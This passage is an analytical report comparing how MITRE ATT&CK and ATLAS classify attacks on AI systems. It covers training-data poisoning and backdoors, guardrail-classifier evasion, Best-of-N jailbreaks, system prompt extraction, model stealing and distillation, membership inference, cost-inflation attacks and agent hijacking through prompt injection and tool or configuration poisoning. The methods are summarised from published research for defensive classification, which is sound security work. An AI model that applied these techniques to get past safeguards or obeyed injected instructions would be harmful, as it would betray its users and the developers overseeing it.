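It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and doing so causes limited harm. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for much larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as writing insecure code. Their numbers fit what Oprea told NIST about an earlier edition of its taxonomy. She said an attacker could poison a model by controlling "a few dozen training samples", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*.

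MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020), the nearest ATT&CK technique, seems at first to cover the poisoning of training data. It describes adversaries who insert, delete or alter stored data to influence a business process or a decision, and poisoned training data does influence decisions. One of its procedure examples is also a close parallel. SUNSPOT, malware used against the software company SolarWinds, swapped a source file just before the build software compiled it, so that the finished product contained a backdoor. A poisoner similarly tampers with training examples so that the trained model contains a backdoor.

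However, the technique assumes that the adversary changes data the victim already holds. MITRE advises defenders to restrict file permissions and watch for unexpected programs modifying stored files, such as anything other than the database software writing to a database. Those measures would catch an intruder who tampered with a company's own training set, but not someone who published 250 web pages and waited for a developer's crawler to collect them, because the crawler is supposed to write to the training set.

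Getting such pages into a training dataset can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that $60 could have poisoned 0.01% of two large image datasets. The datasets were lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought those domains could decide what later users of the datasets would download. ATT&CK covers buying a domain, which was also a step in the ForcedLeak attack, but not poisoning the training data.

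A company that downloads a finished model can record a poisoned one as Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). That category is accurate, but it doesn't separate malicious code from a backdoor in the model's weights, and the difference matters to whoever checks the file. Some malicious model files contain code that runs when software loads them, and a scanner can find that code. A backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues trained consists only of values among the model's billions of weights, so a scanner has no such code to find.

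### Inputs that cause misclassification

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The usual definition is an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label and *f* the model with weights θ. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ, smaller than a limit ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. The limit keeps the change small enough that a person would still read the altered input correctly, so the attack fools only the model.

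*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the best-known case. A classifier labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. Adding a pattern too faint to see made the classifier label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Text has no natural measure of how large a change is, so attackers limit the number of edits or require that the meaning stay the same.

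The models that screen prompts for injections are classifiers too. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six such systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta. They disguised hostile prompts by inserting or replacing characters, and used algorithms to search for wording that a classifier misjudges. In some tests, the altered prompts evaded detection every time, and they still worked on the language model behind the filter. The researchers could also use a model of their own to find which words mattered most, then use those findings to attack a product whose inner workings they couldn't see.

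ATT&CK handles this case reasonably well because the classifier is a security tool. T1027 applies, as it does to encoded prompts, and its sub-technique Binary Padding (T1027.001) covers adding junk data to a malicious file. However, T1027 does not distinguish text that the filter could not decode from text that it decoded fully but misclassified. The two problems need different remedies, since better decoding helps only with the first.

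ATT&CK has no category for deceiving a model that isn't part of a security tool. Suppose a car owner alters a few pixels in a photo so that an insurer's model overestimates the damage. He hasn't hidden malware or broken into a network, and he submitted the photo through the insurer's own claims page. Stored Data Manipulation does not apply because he changed his own photo, not the insurer's data. The closest entry by goal is Financial Theft (T1657), which would cover the money he gained but not how he deceived the model.

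### Jailbreaks

Developers train a model on many harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes it likely to refuse similar requests. These examples cover only some ways to word a request, so an attacker looks for a wording, language or fictional setting in which the model is less likely to refuse.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that this search requires no skill. Their program shuffled some letters in a harmful request, changed the capitalisation at random and sent the result to the model, repeating this until the model complied. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded for 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time.

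If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attack attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the model would look safe in almost any test, yet an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the chance of success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than this calculation predicts, but it does keep rising.

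Added defences have helped less than their developers reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their method to each. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Direct Prompt Injection is the ATT&CK technique closest to a jailbreak. It fits when the jailbreak is one step in an intrusion, such as getting a coding agent to run a command it had refused, but the label doesn't record whether the model refused at first.

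T1699 fits much less well when somebody jailbreaks a public chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, because the attacker receives text and nobody breaks into a network. If the text is malware for use against a third party, ATT&CK can record that the attacker obtained an AI capability (T1588.007), but this describes the event from the later victim's side. T1699 is the only technique that covers the side of the company whose safeguard failed.

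Repeated jailbreak attempts resemble Brute Force (T1110), which covers guessing passwords, but a jailbreak that worked once may not work again, whereas a correct password keeps working for anyone who has it.

### System prompt extraction

The system prompt is in the same context as the user's messages, so a user can ask the model to repeat it. Developers often tell the model to keep the prompt secret, but the model may reveal it anyway.

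An attacker who asks a model for its prompt must still check whether the answer is genuine, because models sometimes invent a plausible prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024) did this by asking in several different ways and comparing the answers, since a genuine prompt tends to come back in similar words each time, whereas invented ones vary. Across 11 models and three collections of prompts, these simple requests recovered the prompt with high probability. They also tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. An attacker could get around it by asking the model to rewrite the prompt in a form the attacker could later convert back.

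The gap here is small. ATT&CK includes the method for extracting a system prompt (T1699), though under Execution, a tactic that fits poorly, as with the shop chatbot. Unlike the other things an attacker can extract from a model, the system prompt also exists as an ordinary text file, so the developer can search the chat logs for its text and confirm the leak. If the prompt contained a password or an access key, Unsecured Credentials (T1552) would describe the most serious part of the leak.

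### Copying a model through its API

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret and let customers query it over the internet, through an interface called an API. The answers contain some information about the weights, and a customer who collects enough of them can copy part of the model or imitate its behaviour.

Copying a part of the weights exactly takes some linear algebra. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

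$$z = W h$$

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is much shorter, perhaps 2,000 numbers. However many prompts the attacker sends, the score lists *z* can vary in only as many independent directions as *h* has numbers. The attacker can count those directions to find the model's width, and use the directions themselves to recover the matrix *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They recovered one layer of each model, far short of a working copy.

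In distillation, an attacker collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones, which gives the attacker a useful model but not an exact copy. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with all three companies and is the only source for these figures, but it has server records that outsiders lack.

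None of ATT&CK's Exfiltration techniques describes what happened. Exfiltration Over Web Service covers an adversary who sends stolen data out of a victim's network through a legitimate service. Here the service itself returned each answer, as it does for every customer. No single exchange was a theft, and a student could have asked the same question as part of ordinary use. The volume, the purpose and the breach of the terms of service made it an attack.

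ATT&CK does cover an intruder who breaks into a developer's storage and copies the file of weights. It describes this about as well as the theft of any other large file, with Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) or Data from Local System (T1005), followed by whichever Exfiltration technique matches how the intruder transfers the file out.

### Recovering training data and testing for membership

Models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that occur often. An attacker can recover a memorised passage by giving the model the beginning and asking it to continue.

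Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tried this with whole books on four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, checked whether it continued correctly, and then repeatedly asked it to go on. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the shuffled-letters jailbreak. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and soon refused to continue, after reproducing 4.0%. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures show what is possible but do not rank the models.

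Popular novels are an easy case because many copies circulate online. The same method more directly threatens a company that has trained a model on its own customer records.

Membership inference asks for less. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For a model that a hospital trained on patients with one disease, a yes would reveal a diagnosis. Statisticians would recognise this as a test between two hypotheses, that the record *x* was in the training set *D* or that it wasn't. The attacker measures the model's loss on the record, written ℓ(*x*), and computes a likelihood ratio:

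$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\big(\ell(x) \mid x \in D\big)}{p\big(\ell(x) \mid x \notin D\big)}$$

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more members. The attacker estimates the two probabilities by training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and comparing the record's loss between the two groups.

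That takes a lot of compute for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did it for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its score stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen outsider does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with that result could make a somewhat better guess about a patient but could not be confident.

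Both attacks resemble the Collection tactic in their goal, and the nearest technique is Data from Information Repositories. It covers adversaries who take documents from a place where an organisation stores them, such as a shared library or a customer database. A model holds a training document only as a tendency to produce certain words after certain others, so no access log shows that someone opened it. Membership inference fits the technique even less well, since the attacker takes no document and learns only how likely it is that a given record was in the training data.

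### Inputs that run up computing cost

The compute needed to answer a query depends on how much text the language model processes and produces. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so a short question can take very little compute or a great deal.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, exploited this by hiding a decoy puzzle in web content that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the puzzle and then answered the question correctly. This made the models up to 46 times slower on one set of questions and up to 18 times slower on another. They tested OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, all since superseded. The user would wait longer for an answer, and the application's owner would pay for the extra computation.

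ATT&CK has two possible matches under Impact. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) lists financial cost as a harm and includes "LLMJacking", in which an adversary uses a victim's access to cloud-hosted AI models. Sysdig, the security company that named the practice, estimated in May 2024 that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, Amazon's extension of the technique for its Bedrock service, lists the log events that record each model call and suggests policies that limit which accounts can make them.

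But MITRE limits the technique to compromised services, and its detection advice concerns unusual identities and regions. In the OverThink attack, the usual application made the calls on behalf of a genuine user, and nobody compromised an account.

Application Exhaustion Flood (T1499.003) is closer because it covers repeated requests to a resource-intensive feature, which fairly describes sending a reasoning model hard puzzles. If the puzzle arrives in a web page, Indirect Prompt Injection can describe how it reached the model. This threat needs a new category least of the seven, because the existing labels omit only that a single request may be enough and that the service may stay available while its cost rises.

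### Why the gap exists

MITRE's rule about evidence partly explains these gaps, since membership inference and the poisoning of large models appear mainly in research papers. But it does not explain why distillation is absent, since Anthropic has reported it from its own service, or why jailbreaks fit poorly, since people use them every day. The obstacle for these two is the kind of event that ATT&CK describes.

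ATT&CK's techniques act on things a defender can inspect, such as files, accounts, processes and connections. A model-level attack alters or exploits a model's weights or the probability of a response. Comparing a file with a known good copy reveals most tampering, but this doesn't work for a poisoned model, because training changes every weight and the developer never had a clean version to compare with. No one can find the backdoor by reading the file either, as an analyst might with a malicious script.

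Randomness in a model's output also makes it hard to tell whether an attack took place. An exploit for a software flaw usually works on every machine with that flaw, so an investigator can reproduce it. A language model normally picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so an investigator who sends the attacker's exact words may get a refusal. This also makes a fix difficult to confirm, because a prompt that fails a hundred times may still succeed on the next attempt. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their defences. If no final fix is available, recording a jailbreak as "mitigated" means less than recording a software flaw that way.

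Timing complicates ATT&CK mapping mainly for poisoning. The attacker publishes the documents, a crawler collects them, a developer trains the model on them, and a customer deploys it, possibly a year later and in another country. An ATT&CK mapping can include preparation that happened long before an intrusion, but nobody may be able to trace the backdoor to the documents that caused it. By the time anyone notices the backdoor, the web page may be gone, and the customer never had a record of it.

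Finally, the attack often causes no computer or network event that differs from normal use. A distillation query, a membership test and a customer's question all produce one request and one answer. ATT&CK uses data components, such as Process Creation or Network Traffic Flow, to describe what defenders can record. MITRE revised many of these for the Enterprise matrix in v20 but added none, so a prompt or a model's answer has to go under a general heading such as Application Log Content. Even a complete log of prompts would not show which queries were part of the same attack.

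Poisoning and distillation would deserve their own entries under the design paper's test, since defenders need different records to detect them and different measures to stop them. ATT&CK leaves out most such threats because MITRE requires observed use and focuses on intrusions.

### Are the surrounding steps enough?

A supporter of ATT&CK could reply that attacks on models usually also involve steps that ATT&CK covers. To copy Claude's behaviour on the scale Anthropic reported, someone had to create thousands of false accounts, which is Establish Accounts (T1585), and route the traffic through intermediaries that disguised its origin. Someone who poisons a company's own dataset first has to get into the repository. Someone who steals model weights has to exfiltrate them like any other file. Security teams can act on all of these steps without a category for what happens inside the model.

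The reply is strongest for companies that use models but don't train them, since they mostly face other problems. Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (July 2026), a security vendor's report, found the most public reports, counting both incidents and research, on the abuse of tools and agents and on the supply chain. ATT&CK covers both areas fairly well. But Intrinsec also uses ATLAS alongside ATT&CK for AI-specific techniques, and its list of threats includes the poisoning of document collections that assistants search, which can affect a company that has never trained a model.

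For developers, the reply holds only if the attacker needs to break in or work at scale. The distillation campaigns needed thousands of accounts because Anthropic limits what one account may do and bars customers in some countries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a layer of OpenAI's models with only ordinary API access, and a jailbreak needs only one account. An attacker who poisons training data through their own website needs no access to the developer's systems.

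Stopping one of the steps around an attack on a model may also fail to undo the damage. When Anthropic closes a fraudulent account, it stops further copying through that account, but the copier can still use the answers already collected. A developer who discovers poisoned pages can remove them from the next dataset, but the current model keeps its backdoor until someone retrains or replaces it. If an incident report listed only the domain purchase and the altered data, the team running that model would have no reason to retrain or replace it.

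## How far do ATLAS and other schemes fill the gaps?

ATT&CK has no technique for poisoning a model's training data, but ATLAS does. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, defines Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) as manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model. Under the same entry, the resulting behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is gone. If an incident report used that label, the team running the model would know that deleting the data may not be enough.

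ATLAS has entries for most of the other gaps. But many of these entries are based on researchers' demonstrations, and the links between ATLAS and ATT&CK are incomplete and partly out of date.

### How MITRE built ATLAS

MITRE describes ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary. The July 2026 release of ATLAS (2026.07) has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. Fourteen of its tactics each refer to an ATT&CK tactic, and together they cover all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had before April 2026.

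The other two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how the adversary reaches the model, whether by querying it through an API, using a product that contains it, obtaining the whole model or changing what its sensors detect. ATT&CK does not count a customer's question to a chatbot as a step in an attack, but ATLAS does, because that access is all someone needs to start copying the model.

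AI Attack Staging covers preparation for an attack on a model. In one of the oldest ATLAS case studies, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a stand-in for a malware traffic detector, then altered malicious traffic until the stand-in no longer detected it. An adversary can do this work offline, where the victim cannot see it, and MITRE acknowledges that this makes some staging techniques hard to mitigate.

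Each technique in the file also has up to three fields that help with a comparison.

The "attack-reference" field gives the ID of a related ATT&CK technique. By a count of the file, 37 of the 178 entries (21%) have one, made up of 28 techniques and 9 sub-techniques. The true overlap is larger. Among the entries without a reference, User Execution and Stage Capabilities have the same names as ATT&CK techniques, and Generative AI (AML.T0016.002) closely resembles ATT&CK's T1588.007.

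An ATLAS technique can refer to an ATT&CK technique but define it differently. ATLAS's Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) refers to T1189, but it explicitly includes an AI agent that retrieves a web page for its user. This happened in the OpenClaw attack, which is why T1189 fitted it only partly. An analyst who converts the ATLAS label to the ATT&CK one loses the information that an agent retrieved the page.

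The "platforms" field lists the kinds of system an entry applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", meaning ordinary company systems. Of the 37 entries with an ATT&CK reference, 33 apply only to Enterprise, and none applies only to generative or agentic AI. So the acknowledged overlap is almost entirely ordinary intrusion steps that also occur in attacks on AI. None of the 27 entries that apply only to agents has an ATT&CK reference. MITRE has assigned some entries to the wrong platform. For example, it assigns the use of stolen web session cookies only to predictive AI, although the description is about chat histories and agent control panels.

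MITRE grades the evidence for each technique in the "maturity" field. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an adversary has used it in a real incident.

| Maturity | All entries | Entries for agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | 68 | 8 |
| Demonstrated | 92 | 16 |
| Feasible | 18 | 3 |
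| Total | 178 | 27 |

These grades concern attacks on AI systems, so MITRE rates OS Credential Dumping only as Demonstrated, although intruders routinely dump credentials from ordinary computers. Some grades look too low. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, yet its description of the technique cites frauds against real companies, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

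### What ATLAS has for each gap

This table matches the main gaps in ATT&CK v20 to the closest entries in ATLAS. The matches and the last column are an interpretation.

| Gap in ATT&CK | ATLAS entry | Maturity | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | Little |
| Deceiving a model that is not a security tool | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized | Little |
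| Jailbreaks | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Realized | Little, but its tactics fit poorly |
| System prompt extraction | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | Feasible | Little |
| Copying a model through its API | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Realized | Exact recovery of weights |
| Recovering training text | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Demonstrated | Whether the text came from training or a connected source |
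| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Feasible | Little |
| Running up computing cost | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Feasible | Little |
| Instructions in an agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Demonstrated | Little |
| Instructions in an agent's files | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Demonstrated | Little |
| Borrowing an agent's permissions | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated | Whose permissions the agent used |
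| A malicious tool description | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | Demonstrated | Little |
| One agent instructing another in the same application | LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) | Demonstrated | Spread without copying the prompt |

ATLAS is best at filling the gaps in persistence. HiddenLayer's script planted instructions in HEARTBEAT.md, but a defender following the closest ATT&CK technique would have looked for code. ATLAS's Modify AI Agent Configuration technique covers changes to an agent's configuration files, including its system prompt. According to its description, such changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the files. A defender using it would know which files to check before restoring a backup.

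ATLAS also describes EchoLeak more completely than ATT&CK does. No ATT&CK technique covers the step where Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. Copilot was using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and adds the results to a model's context. ATLAS covers this step with RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), in which the adversary places text where the search will find it. LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) covers the end of the attack, when the user's software automatically loads an image from an address containing private data. The only step ATLAS doesn't cover is the detour through Microsoft Teams.

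The ATLAS entry on copying a model covers less than its name suggests. It describes only distillation, in which an adversary collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead calculated one layer of OpenAI's models from the models' outputs, without training a substitute. An analyst could record this attack under the parent entry, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, but would have to explain the method in the procedure.

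MITRE files LLM Jailbreak under Defense Evasion when the adversary wants the model to reveal information or produce harmful content, and under Privilege Escalation when the adversary wants it to call tools. This consistently classifies the technique by the adversary's goal, but it has the same problem as the promptware kill chain. ATLAS uses ATT&CK's definition of Privilege Escalation, which a jailbreak doesn't meet because it changes nobody's permissions.

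AI Agent Tool Invocation comes closer to describing the confused deputy problem. According to MITRE, agents may have tools that users cannot access directly, and an adversary may use the agent to reach them. This covers the stranger who got the sales manager's assistant to send him a contract. MITRE lists the technique under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. But the label is the same whether the agent acted with one employee's access or an administrator's, so the analyst still has to record the agent's level of access separately.

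With more entries, analysts can also classify the same attack in more ways. An analyst could record the stranger's email as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, as RAG Poisoning if the assistant searches old mail, or as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which covers planting content in a source that an agent's tool reads. MITRE says the first and third can describe the same activity. System prompt extraction also has two entries, one under Exfiltration marked Feasible and one under Discovery marked Demonstrated. Anyone who counts attacks by technique would need a rule for choosing between overlapping entries.

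### How agents came into the catalogue

In October 2021, ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies. Most attacks on AI at the time targeted predictive models, such as malware detectors. Release 5.0.0, in October 2025, had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and the total has grown by 59% in the nine months or so since.

Much of that growth concerns agents. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE announced in October 2025. They include stealing credentials, discovering an agent's setup, poisoning its memory or conversation, changing its configuration, collecting data through it and exfiltrating data through its tools. Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits if companies see these attacks as a separate problem. As of July 2026, MITRE rated exfiltration through an agent's tools as Realized and the other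 13 as Demonstrated.

Later additions are more detailed. In March 2026 MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), and in July it divided the technique into three:

- In the first, the malicious content is in the tool's description or instructions, which can also change how the model uses other tools.
- In the second, it is in the tool's code. An email tool might send each message correctly but add a hidden copy to the attacker. MITRE rates this one as Realized and cites a malicious email tool that stole users' messages in this way.
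- In the third, it is in the results that the tool returns.

ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise makes no such distinction.

Developers have started to use these entries. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the project's community, uses ATLAS to describe threats to the agent, its connections to messaging services and its marketplace for add-ons. ATLAS suits this purpose because developers want to anticipate attacks on their products, so a demonstrated attack is as useful to them as an observed one.

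### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases that had become public within ten days:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the internet, read credentials from a configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by prompting it |
| 26 January | Researchers published a poisoned add-on, or "skill", and exploited flaws in the marketplace's API that helped it reach over 4,000 downloads in an hour |
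| 1 February | A researcher showed that one click on a link could change OpenClaw's configuration, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the host computer (CVE-2026-25253) |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions and control OpenClaw remotely |

MITRE mapped each case to ATLAS and combined the results in a graph. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, and modification of the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026) called these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

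That description is too strong, because researchers carried out all four cases, and the graph therefore shows how researchers attacked one product during ten days. The report uses a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely it is in the real world, but maturity records only whether someone has carried out the technique and how realistic the conditions were. A technique that researchers have demonstrated many times may still be rare among criminals.

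A common technique is also not necessarily a chokepoint, a step that attackers cannot avoid and that defenders can therefore usefully block. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack does not mention prompt injection, so a perfect filter for hostile prompts might not have stopped it. Modifying the configuration is a better candidate, since both that attack and HiddenLayer's depended on changing what OpenClaw would do later. But MITRE's table of countermeasures listed the mitigations for this technique as "Still Under Investigation".

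MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but notes that adversaries or researchers had already used or demonstrated all the techniques elsewhere. Six current entries in the data file are dated 30 January 2026, shortly before the report, and are probably among the seven. Four of the six (Escape to Host, Malicious Link and two entries for exploiting software flaws) have ATT&CK references and were new mainly in the sense that ATLAS had not included them before. The entry for using an agent as a command and control channel (AML.T0108) adds more, because ATT&CK's closest technique describes only the connection.

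The investigation is still useful as a set of worked examples. It links most of the weaknesses to countermeasures, such as restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered its context. The sales manager's assistant, for example, could ask her before sending anything once it has read a stranger's email. Only 4 of ATLAS's 37 mitigations refer to one in ATT&CK, so a reader of ATT&CK alone would be especially likely to miss this kind of advice.

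### Where the two catalogues meet

Since October 2026, prompt injection has had IDs in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. Indirect prompt injection is T1698 in ATT&CK and AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS. Direct prompt injection is T1699 in ATT&CK and AML.T0051.000 in ATLAS. The July release of ATLAS predates ATT&CK v20, so its prompt injection entries do not refer to either ATT&CK technique.

Adding those references would leave two ATLAS entries without an exact counterpart: the general entry for prompt injection and Triggered (AML.T0051.002), which covers injections that take effect after a user's action or some other event. Triggered overlaps with the direct and indirect types because it describes when the text takes effect, while they describe how it arrived. The calendar invitation whose text took effect only after the user said "thanks" was both indirect and triggered.

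The catalogues also appear to disagree about the evidence. In July 2026 ATLAS rated indirect prompt injection as Demonstrated, meaning MITRE had not recorded its use in a real incident. Three months later MITRE added it to ATT&CK, which is supposed to contain only observed behaviour. New evidence may have appeared in between, or the ATT&CK team may have used its discretion to accept published research. The ATLAS rating may also have been out of date. The ATLAS entry on Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion cites a report by the security company Check Point on malware that contained a prompt injection meant to fool AI-based detection. This looks like indirect injection, because the instructions are in outside content that the model reads.

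Another mismatch arose in April 2026, when ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still has the old tactic and links it to TA0005, the ID that ATT&CK now uses for Stealth alone. Most ATLAS entries under Defense Evasion, such as hiding a prompt or delaying its effect, fit Stealth. But Modify AI Agent Configuration includes switching off an agent's security settings, which ATT&CK now classes as Defense Impairment. Converting by tactic ID would therefore misfile such a change as Stealth, and the same problem affects older ATT&CK records.

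ATLAS's references to ATT&CK also contain smaller errors. For example, Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both refer to T1211, which fits only the second. The errors are easy to correct, but they show that a person needs to check the references before a company relies on them to combine its records.

Criticism of ATLAS can also be out of date. A March 2026 draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said that ATLAS omits lateral movement and command and control, but MITRE dates the current Lateral Movement tactic to October 2025 and Command and Control to April 2024. A fair criticism is that Lateral Movement has only seven entries, which cover phishing, stolen login material and an agent's tools, and that none specifically describes one agent passing an attacker's instructions to another.

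### Other schemes

Several other schemes cover some of the same attacks, but most of them classify something other than an adversary's behaviour.

OWASP's 2026 list ranks risks to applications that use language models. The ranking helps developers decide what to fix, which is not the purpose of ATT&CK or ATLAS, but it is less useful for reconstructing an attack. "Excessive Agency", the OWASP category that Reddy and Gujral applied to EchoLeak, describes a product that can do more than it should. This weakness exists before anyone attacks the product, so it is not a step in the attack. The sales manager's company could use the list to decide that its assistant should not send email unasked, but an investigator would still need other labels for what the stranger did.

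PIAtlas describes how attackers construct prompt injections in more detail than ATT&CK does. T1698 does not distinguish between white text in an email, forged control tokens on a web page and EchoLeak's ordinary business prose, although these need different defences. A scheme like PIAtlas works well as an addition to T1698, as a procedure adds detail to a technique. It cannot replace a catalogue of whole attacks because it does not cover what the agent does after the injection.

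InjectLab organizes attacks into tactics and techniques, as ATT&CK does, but covers only attacks made through prompts. This suits chatbot testing, where the tester can send only prompts, but it is too narrow for describing an incident. In the OpenClaw attack, InjectLab covers the hostile web page, but the script and the connection to the attacker's server would need ATT&CK.

A paper from April 2026 instead places attacks on a grid, with the layer of the system on one axis and the timescale on the other. Unlike tactics, the grid shows an attack's timescale. EchoLeak took effect within a single answer, SpAIware continued across later conversations, and a poisoned dataset may do harm a year after the attacker published it. An investigator who knows the timescale can judge how far back to search and how long to keep records. But two attacks in the same cell can have quite different goals, so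 a defender who knows only the cell would not know whether to look for stolen data or altered files.

These schemes can therefore be used together. A team might use OWASP's list to choose its priorities, the variants in PIAtlas to test its filters, and ATT&CK and ATLAS to record incidents. But each additional scheme takes time to learn and apply, and a small security team may reasonably stop at one.

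### One catalogue or several?

The best argument for extending ATT&CK is that real attacks cross the boundary between AI and ordinary systems. HiddenLayer's attack began with a prompt injection and continued with a script and a server. A team that records it in two catalogues has to keep two sets of IDs and connect them itself, using incomplete references. ATT&CK also offers more help with detection. In April 2026 its Enterprise matrix had 697 detection strategies and 1,758 analytics, while ATLAS's technique entries have no field for detection. Most security teams already have tools that use ATT&CK, so a technique that appears there reaches them without further work.

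The main obstacle is evidence. The 178 entries in ATLAS fall into three groups:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Already have an ATT&CK reference | 37 |
| No reference, but Realized | 50 |
| No reference, and only Demonstrated or Feasible | 91 |

If MITRE merged the catalogues and kept ATT&CK's rule, it would have to leave out most of the last group, which includes poisoning an agent's memory, modifying its configuration and discovering its tools. Defenders of agents need to know about these techniques before the first confirmed incident, particularly as most incidents never become public. MITRE could relax the rule instead, but then security teams could no longer assume that adversaries use every technique listed in ATT&CK. Teams rely on that assumption when they decide what to look for first.

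Keeping ATLAS separate avoids this choice. ATLAS can accept demonstrations, label them as such, and add entries more often than ATT&CK, whose main releases come about twice a year. The file shows new entries from January, March, April, June and July 2026. ATLAS also has room for attacks that would be out of place in a catalogue of network intrusions, such as a pattern on a T-shirt that confuses a camera. MITRE seems to intend to keep ATLAS, since it has built a knowledge graph of ATLAS and plans an AI agent to draw on it.

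Keeping AI attacks in a separate framework from ATT&CK works only if someone maintains the links between the two. It also lets security teams treat attacks on AI agents as a specialist subject, even though an attack through an email assistant is relevant to the same people who handle phishing.

The case for a new scheme is strongest for things that neither catalogue describes well, such as the source of an agent's authority, the path of an instruction between agents, and effects that appear only in repeated trials. These are properties of a whole system, while both catalogues list discrete actions. But vendors and investigators would have to adopt a third vocabulary, and the scheme would start without the years of incident reports that make ATT&CK useful. The same information could go into the procedure text, or into a format such as Attack Flow that records how steps connect.

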